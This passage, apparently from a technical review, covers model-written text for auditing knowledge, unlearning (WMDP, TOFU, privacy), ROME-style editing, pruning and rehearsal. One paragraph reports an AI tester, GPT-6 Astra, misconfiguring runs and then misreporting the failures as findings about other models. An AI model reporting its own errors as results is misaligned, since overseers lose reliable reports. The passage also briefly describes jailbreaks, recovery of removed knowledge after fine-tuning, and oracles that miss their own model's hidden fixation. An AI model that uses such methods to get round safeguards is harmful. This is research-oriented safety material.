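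However, the questioning only reaches subjects that the model mentions. Suppose a model can answer many questions about a small village. It would name the country when asked about the village, but only the largest cities when asked about the country. If no other answer mentions the village, the questioning never reaches it. The list will also miss a subject if the model doesn't classify its name as worth following up, or if the subject is more than ten steps from Vannevar Bush.

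The triple format leaves out other kinds of knowledge. A triple can record that a compound is toxic, but it can't easily record how to make the compound, which steps tend to fail or how to adapt the procedure when an ingredient is missing. Knowledge that depends on a long context, or that the model expresses only in another language, may not appear either. An editor who used a list of triples to decide what to remove from a model would miss whatever the list left out.

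The results also depend on how the program prompts the model. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* studies how reproducible they are and how robust they are to such choices. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, acknowledges that a better prompt might bring out more and that methods like this "always inform about lower bounds" on factual knowledge. This holds only for verified facts, because a language model can also invent plausible triples, which count towards the 101 million without being knowledge.

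### Showing presence and showing absence

A model has a capability if at least one reasonable prompt brings it out reliably, and lacks it only if no such prompt does. One well-checked set of successes can show that a capability is present, regardless of who wrote the prompts, but a claim that it is absent covers every reasonable prompt somebody might write.

Self-written tests are better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. Suppose GPT-4o proposes twenty varied riddles with 17 clues each and solves all of them, and a program confirms the answers. This shows that GPT-4o can solve such riddles, even if it chose them because it is good at them. To claim that it solves most riddles people ask about, an auditor would need a representative sample of those riddles.

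To show that a model has a capability, an auditor still needs an answer key that doesn't come from the model, enough attempts to rule out luck, and some assurance that the model hasn't memorized the solutions. Some capabilities are difficult to verify. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked GPT-4o to invent a language for a species that navigates by echoes, and Lu and colleagues concede that answers to such tasks are extremely hard to score definitively.

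If a capability never appears, the model may lack it, may never have proposed a task that requires it, or may have refused to use it. The jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found show that a refusal is poor evidence of inability.

More sampling solves only part of this problem. If an auditor draws 1,000 independent prompts from a model and none brings out a certain capability, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the model's prompts would do so. But that limit applies only to prompts the model writes, and a specialist who wanted the capability might bring it out with the first prompt. Reweighting cannot help, because it only adjusts scores the test has already produced.

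Errors in a test can also look like missing capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person reading only the final report might have concluded that the models could not do the tasks.

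Even a direct search for a model's peculiarities can miss them if the search relies on the same model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a network's activations. They trained one model to be fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. The same happened with 20 models that each had a secret word. An auditor who found nothing unusual in the Italian-food model using its own oracle could have detected the fixation with the other oracle.

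## Can a model's own text define the knowledge to be removed?

A model's own list of what it knows can leave things out. Omissions make an audit report incomplete, but they matter more when somebody uses the list to edit the model, because the model may keep a fact that its owner believes is gone. The usual way to remove knowledge is unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it loses, for example, a person's address or the text of a copyrighted novel.

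### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning requires two sets of examples. The forget set $D_f$ represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ represents the knowledge to keep. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

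A language model's ordinary loss on a text is low when the model gives that text a high probability. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, uses the negative of this loss as $\ell_{\text{forget}}$. Training then raises the ordinary loss on the forget set while the second term keeps it low on the retain set. Because the ordinary loss can grow without limit, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin a model.

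*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes two newer methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget texts as bad answers and moves the model away from its original behaviour on them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations at one layer towards random values on forget texts and keeps them near their original values on retain texts. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls RMU widely used and notes that an edit can target only part of a forget text, such as the answer in a question-answer pair.

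Ideally, the edited model would behave as if it had never seen the unwanted data. With a small classifier, researchers can check this by training a new network without those data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for a large language model. In practice, the edit is therefore defined by the forget set, the texts used to train the model to forget. This training changes the model's behaviour on those texts directly, and on other texts only as far as the change generalizes. If the forget set contains an address in one wording, the model may still reveal it in another.

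### An outside model as the author

Experts have written or selected some forget sets by hand. WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge, includes a biosecurity forget set of research papers, a cybersecurity forget set of passages from GitHub, and multiple-choice questions to test whether unlearning worked. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that creating forget sets this way may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and propose having a language model write a textbook instead.

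Given only the name of a domain, GPT-4o-mini lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, and then five chapters per bullet point, for a total of 4,000 chapters. The forget set is the 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters.

The textbook worked as well as the experts' papers for Mistral-7B but not for Llama-3-8B. Mistral-7B answered 67.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning and 30.9% after RMU with either set. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the experts' papers, but only to 49.2% with the textbook.

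The textbook worked better than the novels for removing knowledge of Harry Potter. RMU with excerpts from the novels reduced Llama-3's accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 75.6% to 36.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 75.3% to 20.6%. With the textbook, accuracy fell to 26.2% on Harry Potter and only to 73.3% on mathematics. Novels contain a lot of ordinary English and may state few of the facts in the questions directly, so real text is not necessarily the better forget set.

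Varied text seems to help in some domains. When Zhu and colleagues asked for chapters directly, without subdomains, levels or bullet points, the chapters repeated each other more. The combined score for forgetting and preserving other abilities fell from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter and from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity, but hardly changed for cybersecurity.

These results depend on a real benchmark as well as the synthesized text. For each forget set, the researchers tried many training settings and kept the three with the best combined score, which included accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Someone editing a model in a domain without a benchmark could not choose settings this way.

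### The target model as the author

A textbook by GPT-4o-mini covers what GPT-4o-mini knows. The target model may know other things, or know the same things in other words. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, therefore argue that the target model should write its own forget set, and they support this with a mathematical argument. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the training texts to be forgotten, $q$ the distribution of the texts that replace them, and $g$ the average gradient, which sets the direction in which the weights move. Then

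$$\| g(q) - g(p_f) \| \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how much the texts in one distribution would have to change to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes between similar texts. Xu and colleagues assume that the target model's text is closer to $p_f$ than an outside model's text, because the target model learned from those data. They conclude that the gradient on the target model's text is also closer to the gradient on $p_f$.

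The assumption is plausible but unproven. A language model does not reproduce its training data evenly, and an outside model may have learned from many of the same web pages. Even if the assumption holds, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula gives only an upper limit on each error. If the limits were 2 for the target model and 3 for the outside model, the actual errors could still be 1.5 and 0.5, so we need experiments to settle the question.

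Xu and colleagues' method, BiForget, first has the target model list concepts or characters from the domain and then write about each of them at several temperatures. Generation stops when further text barely changes the average distance between passages. A second stage adds 1,000 passages from adversarial prompts designed to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss. It also generates up to 1,000 question-answer pairs and keeps those whose least likely tokens still have a fairly high probability, a sign of memorization. GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates once, in advance, and the target model wrote all the text.

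The stopping rule detects when the model stops producing varied text, which may happen before it has covered the domain. A model that keeps writing about the same twenty viruses would satisfy the rule even if it could answer questions about fifty. The memorization filter has a similar weakness, since it favours text the model produces with confidence.

The table below lists the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP questions after unlearning with RMU, ELM or OBLIVIATE. Before unlearning, the model scored 71.09% on biosecurity and 47.21% on cybersecurity.

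| Domain | Forget set | RMU | ELM | OBLIVIATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Official | 28.42% | 32.21% | 32.13% |
| Biosecurity | Textbook | 32.99% | 60.21% | 59.23% |
| Biosecurity | Self-written | 26.54% | 29.32% | 24.43% |
| Cybersecurity | Official | 26.32% | 27.13% | 25.72% |
| Cybersecurity | Textbook | 27.22% | 45.29% | 27.98% |
| Cybersecurity | Self-written | 28.58% | 33.87% | 26.52% |

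In biosecurity, self-written text led to the lowest accuracy with all three methods, and the self-written set was less than half the size of either alternative. With RMU, all three sets brought the model fairly close to guessing, so the two-point advantage over the official set is weak evidence for self-written text. With ELM and OBLIVIATE, self-written text led to accuracy about 30 points or more lower than the textbook did.

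In cybersecurity, the official set did best throughout. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which limits what it can write. If they are right, self-written text works worst where the model's knowledge is patchy. But their explanation is probably incomplete, because the harm from a poor forget set also depends on the unlearning method. The same self-written text left the model within a point of the official result with OBLIVIATE but almost seven points above it with ELM.

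The textbook results also differ between the two studies, although both started from the same model and drew on the same ranges of settings. For Llama-3 and RMU, Zhu and colleagues measured 49.2% on biosecurity with their textbook, and Xu and colleagues measured 32.99%. With ELM, the studies disagree about which text causes more forgetting. Zhu and colleagues found more with the textbook (45.0%) than with the official set (56.7%), while Xu and colleagues found much less with the textbook (60.2%) than with the official set (32.2%). Because results differ by 15 to 25 points between the studies, it is hard to attribute smaller differences within one table to who wrote the text.

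### A direct comparison of authors

BiForget differs from the textbook method in its prompts, its stopping rule and its adversarial stage, as well as in its author. Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which three models followed the same textbook procedure. They then used each textbook to edit two of the models with a method called representation rerouting. These are the accuracies on biosecurity questions after the edit:

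| Edited model | Before | Text by GPT-4o-mini | Text by Mistral | Text by Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 67.5% | 31.8% | 27.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3 | 71.0% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% |

Mistral forgot most with its own text, which fits the argument for self-written text. But Llama-3 forgot least with its own textbook, which was also the worst one for Mistral. In this experiment, the quality of the author mattered more than whether the author was also the target. For Harry Potter, all six combinations brought accuracy to between 24% and 27%, so the choice of author made almost no difference.

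Xu and colleagues also compared text written by different models, but they measured its relevance instead of how much the target model forgot. They projected passages onto a plane and measured the distance from the centre of the most typical ones to the domain's keyword. For Harry Potter, the target model's text was 14.9 from the keyword, compared with 18.0 for Llama-3's text and 19.7 for text from Qwen2.5, another open model. The target's lead over Llama-3 is small, only slightly more than the standard deviation of the target's own distance over five runs, which was 2.8.

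More importantly, relevance in this sense is a poor predictor of how much knowledge a text removes. In biosecurity, the textbook was closer to the keyword than the official papers (29.7 versus 44.4), yet unlearning with the official papers removed more knowledge with every method. A passage that repeats the word "biosecurity" could be very close to the keyword and contain no hazardous facts.

The evidence for using self-written text is better when the aim is to forget almost everything. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that would be useful in one field, such as medicine, and unable to help with anything harmful. Their forget set is text sampled from the model itself, and the loss pushes the model's predictions on that text towards equal probabilities for every token. The retain set is medical instructions and answers. Under otherwise identical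 conditions, the model's own text produced more forgetting than text from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed collection.

Sasaki and colleagues also varied how they sampled the text. The length of the generated user messages mattered much more than the length of the replies, which they take as a sign that covering many kinds of input is especially important. Moderately random sampling worked better than very cautious or very random sampling. However, broad forgetting doesn't require deciding what belongs to one subject, which is the harder part of most requests.

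### Starting from a person's name

Requests under privacy law are usually narrow, such as one person asking for a model to forget them. Sending the developer a file of everything to be forgotten would expose the same information again. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a name, or a name and a one-line description, and gets the rest from the target model.

Their method, MAGE, asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the people, places and things mentioned in each reply. It scores each item $v$ by the share of replies that mention it:

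$$s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \text{Entities}(y_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th reply and $N$ is 10. MAGE keeps items above a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, queries the model about the person again in connection with each item, and repeats this for two or three steps. The model then uses the resulting network of associations to write questions whose answer is the person's name, such as "Which artist released 'Blank Space' in 2014?"

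Li and colleagues interpret the score as the strength of a memory, but it may be closer to a measure of how readily the model mentions something. With a threshold of 0.3, an item has to appear in at least three of ten replies. A fact that the model mentions in one reply out of ten on average has only a 7% chance of passing in a given round, even if the model would state it correctly whenever asked.

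For eight famous people, MAGE worked about as well as outside text. With NPO, the overlap between Llama-2's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.68 to 0.33 using MAGE, and to 0.37 using questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia. Models are trained on a lot of text about famous people, and a benchmark built from Wikipedia tests the facts that models are most likely to generate.

TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose biographies researchers add to a model by fine-tuning, better represents private people. Its official forget set contains the exact facts that were added, so comparing it with sets the model writes itself is an oracle comparison that measures how much is lost when synthesized data replaces real data. DirectQA, a simpler method, asks the model to write questions and answers about the author and then check them. Lower numbers mean more forgetting.

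| Forget set | Gradient ascent: probability of correct answer | Gradient ascent: overlap | NPO: probability of correct answer | NPO: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before unlearning* | *0.995* | *0.949* | *0.995* | *0.949* |
| Official | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| MAGE | 0.149 | 0.450 | 0.073 | 0.249 |
| DirectQA | 0.426 | 0.452 | 0.439 | 0.493 |

The official set removed more by every measure. Li and colleagues then checked which parts of the planted biographies the self-written sets contained. MAGE had recovered places and years of birth, genres, awards and books, but not gender or parents' jobs. DirectQA did recover the parents' jobs, so the model knew them and MAGE's prompts had not elicited them. Parents' jobs were also the most frequent attribute in the comparison.

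Gaps in a forget set appear to matter more than errors. When Li and colleagues lowered the share of knowledge the set had to cover, forgetting became weaker, but when they varied the share of true statements in the set from 0% to 100%, forgetting barely changed. They suggest that matching the model's memorized patterns matters more than accuracy. If entirely false statements about a singer work as well as true ones, the edit is unlikely to be removing facts one at a time. It may instead make the model less able to connect anything with the singer's name, which would also explain why performance on related people and topics dropped.

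When the editor already has the facts, the target model can still help by rephrasing them. The official set in TOFU asks about each fact in a fixed format. BiForget adds the model's own paraphrases so that the edit does not depend on one wording. Xu and colleagues report forget quality, which is higher when the edited model is harder to distinguish from one that never learned the facts. On the smallest TOFU set, paraphrases raised forget quality from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE and from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU. On the largest, the gain with OBLIVIATE was only 0.01. Rephrasing avoids the problem of missing facts because the editor, not the model, chooses the facts.

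### Personal records and an oracle comparison

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an editor can remove personal records without having them. They planted 500 records in the training data of Pythia models, repeating each between 10 and 100 times. They then compared the results of unlearning with the true records and with the pseudo-samples from their inverter. The loss applies only to selected tokens:

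$$\mathcal{J} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}$ is the average loss on the names, numbers and other sensitive details in a passage, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}$ is the average loss on the words around them. Training raises the first and keeps the second low, so the surrounding words act as a small retain set. Zhou and colleagues compared this selective loss with gradient ascent on whole passages in a 410-million-parameter model. When both methods reduced leakage to the same level, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 8.83 with the selective loss and over 40,000 with gradient ascent on whole passages.

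The original model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia text, reproduced the sensitive ending of a record exactly in 21.40% of attempts. This fell to 0% after unlearning with either the true records or the pseudo-samples. The next table gives a stricter measure, the share of records from which the model revealed at least one sensitive detail. MNLI is a set of sentence pairs for testing reasoning.

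| Training text | Parameters | Before | True records | Pseudo-samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 160 million | 9.80% | 2.20% | 2.40% |
| Wikipedia | 410 million | 36.80% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 billion | 32.20% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| MNLI | 160 million | 38.60% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| MNLI | 410 million | 45.20% | 1.80% | 1.00% |
| MNLI | 1.4 billion | 50.20% | 1.80% | 1.20% |

Using pseudo-samples instead of real records did little harm here. For the largest Wikipedia model, the difference between 2% and 3% is five records out of 500, and in the MNLI experiments the pseudo-samples did slightly better than the real records. Perplexity and accuracy also stayed close to those obtained with real records.

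However, the pseudo-samples were made partly from the planted data, which supplied their templates, so the forget set has the same phrasing as the records it is meant to remove. Zhou and colleagues also trained only one inverter, on the 410-million-parameter model, and reused it for the other two sizes, so the pseudo-samples are less likely to contain anything specific to each model's memory. Running the same edit on the filled-in templates, without inversion, would show how much the inverter contributes.

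The edit probably works on a type of information rather than on individual records. Using 100 pseudo-samples reduced leakage almost as much as using 500, even though 100 samples could not have matched all 500 records one by one. Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to an original Pythia model with no planted records. Given the beginning of an IP address, the edited model completed it with different but equally plausible digits. This shows that the model's answers changed, but it doesn't show that a private record was removed, because nobody knows which records the model had memorized.

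Changing how a model fills in all IP addresses may be enough for many privacy complaints. It would not help someone who wants the model to forget one false story about them but still discuss them accurately, because there is no type of token to suppress.

### Checking what remains

These studies could measure their gaps because they had tests from another source: the experts' questions, the planted biographies and the planted records. An editor who has none of these might ask the target model to write the test as well, but such a test tends to miss the same facts that the forget set misses.

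Suppose a model knows 100 facts about someone. It mentions each of 80 facts in 5% of the passages it writes, and each of the other 20 in 0.1%. An editor samples 100 passages as a forget set and removes every fact they contain. On average, about 19 facts remain, nearly all of them from the rarely mentioned 20. Another 100 passages from the original model, saved as a test, would contain only about two of those 19 facts. On that test, the edited model would appear to have forgotten almost everything, but it could still answer a direct question about any of the other 17.

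Having the edited model write the test would be even worse, because the edit makes it less likely to mention the subject at all. It is better for a different model to write the test, as long as that model didn't also write the forget set. In the TOFU comparison, DirectQA's questions about parents' jobs would have exposed a gap in MAGE's forget set, even though DirectQA's own forget set was worse overall.

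Even a good set of questions measures only the edited model's answers. Sasaki and colleagues reduced jailbreak success on a small Llama model from about 52% to almost zero, partly by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions were close to uniform. After they fine-tuned an edited model on 400 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the edit had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. Brief fine-tuning on unrelated text is therefore a useful check for remaining knowledge, since the model is unlikely to have learned the harmful material from those examples.

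Inversion is another way to look for traces of removed knowledge. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to small ten-class image classifiers after removing one or three classes. They used activation maximization to make an image for each class. All the images looked like noise to people, but the network's confidence was high on images for the classes it had kept and clearly lower on images for the removed ones.

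When one class had been removed, the method labelled about 98% of classes correctly as kept or removed if it had access to the weights, and about 78% if it could only query the network. With access to the weights, it labelled about 90% correctly when three classes had been removed, and it became much less reliable when more than four had been. Zheng and colleagues compare their results with a guessing rate of 50%, but with one class in ten removed, labelling every class "kept" would be right 90% of the time, and only the version with access to the weights clearly beats that.

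The method reveals which class was removed, which is itself a privacy risk, but not how thoroughly. It worked equally well on networks that Zheng and colleagues had retrained from scratch without the class, which had never learned it. Inversion would also fail in the same way if the edit had only blocked the output and left the knowledge in place. In Hinton and colleagues' digit reader, for example, correcting a single constant recovered most of the missed 3s.

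## Can synthesized inputs protect the knowledge an edit should leave alone?

A request to remove or correct something names its subject, so an editor who removes a person's address can find gaps in the forget set by asking the model about that address afterwards. The retain set, however, has to represent everything else the model can do. If it contains only English prose and the edit ruins the model's Welsh, the training loss won't counteract the damage, and a test made from the same kind of text won't reveal it.

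A retain set is meant to keep the model's behaviour as it was, so the original model's answers are the right reference even where they are factually wrong. Labelling text with the model's own answers therefore does little harm here, although it spoils many self-written tests. The main risks of using text written by the target model are that it leaves things out and that it differs from the inputs people actually give the model.

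### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact with a formula instead of a training run. They had traced the recall of facts in GPT models largely to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the point where the model processes the last token of the subject's name. In such a layer, a weight matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key) into another list (the value) that carries what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes $W$ so that the Space Needle's key produces a new value:

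$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Here $k$ is the key of the edited fact and $r$ is the needed change in its value. $C$ describes the keys of ordinary text. It is the average of $uu^\top$ over many such keys $u$, so it records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. Of all the changes to $W$ that produce the new value, this one disturbs the values of the ordinary keys least, measured by the squared difference. The value of any other key $u$ changes by

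$$(\hat{W} - W)\,u = r\;\frac{k^\top C^{-1} u}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit doesn't affect.

ROME uses model-written text to make the edit and real text to limit its side effects. The model writes 20 openings of five or ten tokens, and ROME appends the subject's name to each and averages the resulting keys to get $k$. ROME also puts model-written openings before the statement of the new fact while it searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Subtracting the old value from the new one gives $r$. $C$ comes from 100,000 keys that Meng and colleagues computed on Wikipedia articles.

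### An illustration with two directions

As a made-up example, suppose keys have two components, the edited fact has the key $k = (1,1)$, and ordinary text uses both directions equally, so $C = \mathrm{diag}(1,1)$. An unrelated fact with the key $(0,1)$ then receives $1/(1+1)$, or half, of the change.

Now suppose the editor computes $C$ from synthesized text in which the second direction is rare, and gets $C = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.1)$. Its inverse is $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$, so the same unrelated fact receives $10/(1+10)$, or about 0.91, of the change.

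| Key | Share of the change with accurate $C$ | Share with skewed $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated fact, (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated fact, (0,1) | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Both edits change the edited fact completely, so a test of edit success does not reveal the damage. Measuring the side effects on the synthesized text would be worse than not measuring them, because it makes the skewed edit look far safer than the accurate one. We can score side effects by adding up the squared changes to the two unrelated facts, weighted by how common each direction is in the text. The skewed edit scores 0.09 on the synthesized text but 0.83 on real text, where the accurate edit scores 0.5.

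### Tests that miss the damage

Real edits can also succeed completely while damaging other facts. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false statements for testing edits, CounterFact, and checked each edit against neighbouring facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, they would check whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. They chose such neighbours because their keys are likely to be close to the edited one. In another test, on the zsRE dataset, they checked randomly chosen facts instead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning means ordinary training on the new statement:

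| | Edit success | Neighbouring facts correct | Random facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 78.1% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 40.4% | 23.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 75.4% | 24.2% |

The last column uses different edits and a stricter criterion, so only changes within a column are comparable. Fine-tuning and ROME score equally on edit success and nearly equally on random facts. The serious damage from fine-tuning shows up only in the neighbouring facts. On the larger GPT-J model, fine-tuning again succeeded every time, but the share of correct neighbouring facts fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

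A retain test made of whatever the model happens to write would resemble the random facts more than the neighbours. Such text would rarely be about the Louvre, so an editor has to ask the model for passages about it.

### Wikipedia or the model's own text

An editor without the training data can still compute $C$ from a small amount of other real text. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, originally ran 44 million tokens of Wikipedia through each model, which took 36 hours for GPT-J. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the formula only needs the matrix to have an inverse, which requires about as many independent keys as a key has components. They recommend ten times that number, which for GPT-J is about 164,000 tokens, or less than 0.4% of the original amount. With the smaller sample, edits succeeded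 about as often as before and left about as many neighbouring facts intact. They did not test whether it also protects the model's general abilities.

So there is little reason to synthesize text just to have enough. The better reason is that Wikipedia may represent a model's abilities poorly. It remains the usual choice, and *AnyEdit++* (2026) still follows the convention of using 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

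*Moir* (2026) tested this by computing $C$ from text the target model had written and comparing the results with those from Wikipedia. The edits used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT. *FisherEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit confines the edit to directions that ordinary text does not use more than a certain threshold. A skewed $C$ could therefore do more harm. In the illustration, a threshold of 0.5 would leave only the second direction free, and the unrelated fact $(0,1)$ would receive nearly the whole change.

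For Qwen3, the combined score on six tests of general ability was about 0.60 after editing with the model's own text and about 0.20 after editing with Wikipedia text. Scores on school mathematics and programming fell almost to zero with Wikipedia text but stayed near their original level with the model's own text. For OLMo2 and Llama 3, the choice of text made little difference.

In this comparison, the real text was apparently the skewed sample. Wikipedia contains few worked calculations and little program code, so AlphaEdit may have treated directions that Qwen3 needs for both as free to change. Qwen3's own text presumably contained more of both. But an ability that Qwen3 seldom displays unprompted would still be unprotected, and six standard tests might not detect its loss. The experiments also involved between 100 and 20,000 edits per model. A single ROME edit changes much less, so the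 choice of text may matter less for it.

Pruning provides a similar comparison with more models. SparseGPT runs a small sample of text through a language model and uses the activations to choose which weights to remove and how to adjust the rest. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, had each model generate this sample itself, starting from only the beginning-of-text token. They removed half the weights and measured average accuracy on a range of language tasks.

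| Model | Before pruning | Web text | Wikipedia | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 49.7% | 48.3% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 65.8% | 54.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 57.3% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

The models' own text worked better than Wikipedia for all five models, and about as well as general web text. Its lead was largest for Phi-2, which learned from a lot of text written by GPT-3.5, so web pages may resemble its training data less.

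However, Williams and colleagues made Gemma, Mistral and Llama start each text with a common English word, because these models also write in other languages and the tests were in English. That makes the comparison fair, but the table can't show how pruning affected the models' other languages.

*LOKI* (2026) derives the protected directions from the model's weights, so it doesn't require choosing a text. It also avoids computing $C$, which took about 25 hours on a fast processor for all layers of Llama 3 8B. But the weights alone don't show how often people's inputs use each direction, which $C$ was meant to measure.

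### Replaying synthesized images

Adding knowledge to a network can erase what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix some of the old training data with the new, and Yin and colleagues tested whether DeepInversion images could replace that old data. They started with a ResNet-18 that recognizes the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added 200 species of birds, 102 kinds of flowers, or both in turn. While adding these, they also trained the network to reproduce its original outputs on 250 synthesized images per old class. For an oracle comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same number of real ImageNet photographs. The next table gives the accuracy on the old classes, which started at 69.8%.

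| Classes added | Synthesized images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.54% | 68.09% |
| Flowers | 68.03% | 68.73% |
| Birds, then flowers | 64.10% | 67.16% |

Synthesized images lose 0.7 to 3.1 points on the old classes, which is a good result. The combined scores that Yin and colleagues emphasize make the loss look smaller. With flowers added, synthesized images come out slightly ahead, at 80.85% against 80.71%. That average gives 102 kinds of flowers the same weight as 1,000 ImageNet classes, so better performance on the new classes offsets some of the loss on the old ones.

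Birds and flowers also look quite different from most of ImageNet. When Yin and colleagues instead split one dataset into old and new classes at random, DeepInversion did no better than an earlier method that uses no old images, and sometimes did slightly worse.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found out why in *Always Be Dreaming*. The network is trained on only synthesized images of the old classes and only real photographs of the new ones, so it can separate old from new by telling synthesized images from real ones, without learning what distinguishes the objects. It then tends to assign real photographs of old classes to new classes because the photographs look real.

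They checked this on CIFAR-100 by training a network on ten classes and then on ten more, with synthesized images standing in for the first ten. Afterwards, average activations near the end of the network were closer between photographs of the old and new classes than between photographs and synthesized images of the old classes.

Their remedy removes the incentive for this shortcut. The network learns the new classes only by distinguishing them from each other, so recognizing a synthesized image no longer helps. A second loss keeps the internal features that matter most for the old classes close to their previous values. Only the final layer learns to separate old classes from new, using features it can't change. Here is the accuracy on all 100 classes after the network learned them in 5, 10 or 20 stages:

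| Protection for the old classes | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| DeepInversion | 18.8% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Smith and colleagues' method | 43.9% | 33.7% | 20.0% |
| Best method with 2,000 stored photographs | 53.7% | 45.9% | 37.5% |
| *All classes learned together* | *69.9%* | *69.9%* | *69.9%* |

With ten stages, restoring the ordinary classification loss cut the new method's accuracy from 33.7% to 16.5%, which supports the explanation. The new method is still 10 to 18 points less accurate than using stored photographs, and the gap is widest with 20 stages. The stored collection has only about 20 photographs per class, so even a few real images help a lot here.

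An editor who checked the old classes with more synthesized images would probably miss the failure. The network has learned to assign such images to old classes, so it could classify them correctly while misclassifying nearly every real photograph from those classes.

The same shortcut may affect edits to language models. If the forget set contains real documents and the retain set contains text the model wrote, training can reduce both losses by making the model behave differently on the two styles. The edited model might then do badly on harmless documents written by people. Drawing both sets from the same kind of source would make this less likely.

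### Language models that rehearse on their own text

Language models have done much better with synthesized rehearsal. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks one after another, including question answering, summarization and translation. Before each new task, they gave the original model two examples of an earlier task and had it generate more like them. The most recently trained version then replaced the original model's answers with its own, because it had learned the earlier task and the original model had not. The researchers grouped the resulting examples into 20 clusters and kept those nearest the cluster centres.

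After the last task, they scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers, and averaged the scores over three task orders.

| Material for rehearsal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.03 |
| 1% of the real examples | 49.67 |
| 10% of the real examples | 50.32 |
| The model's own examples | 52.16 |
| *All tasks learned together from real data* | *53.05* |

With ten tasks, rehearsing on the model's own examples scored 63.23, compared with 61.49 for rehearsing on a tenth of the real data and 64.69 for training on all the real data at once.

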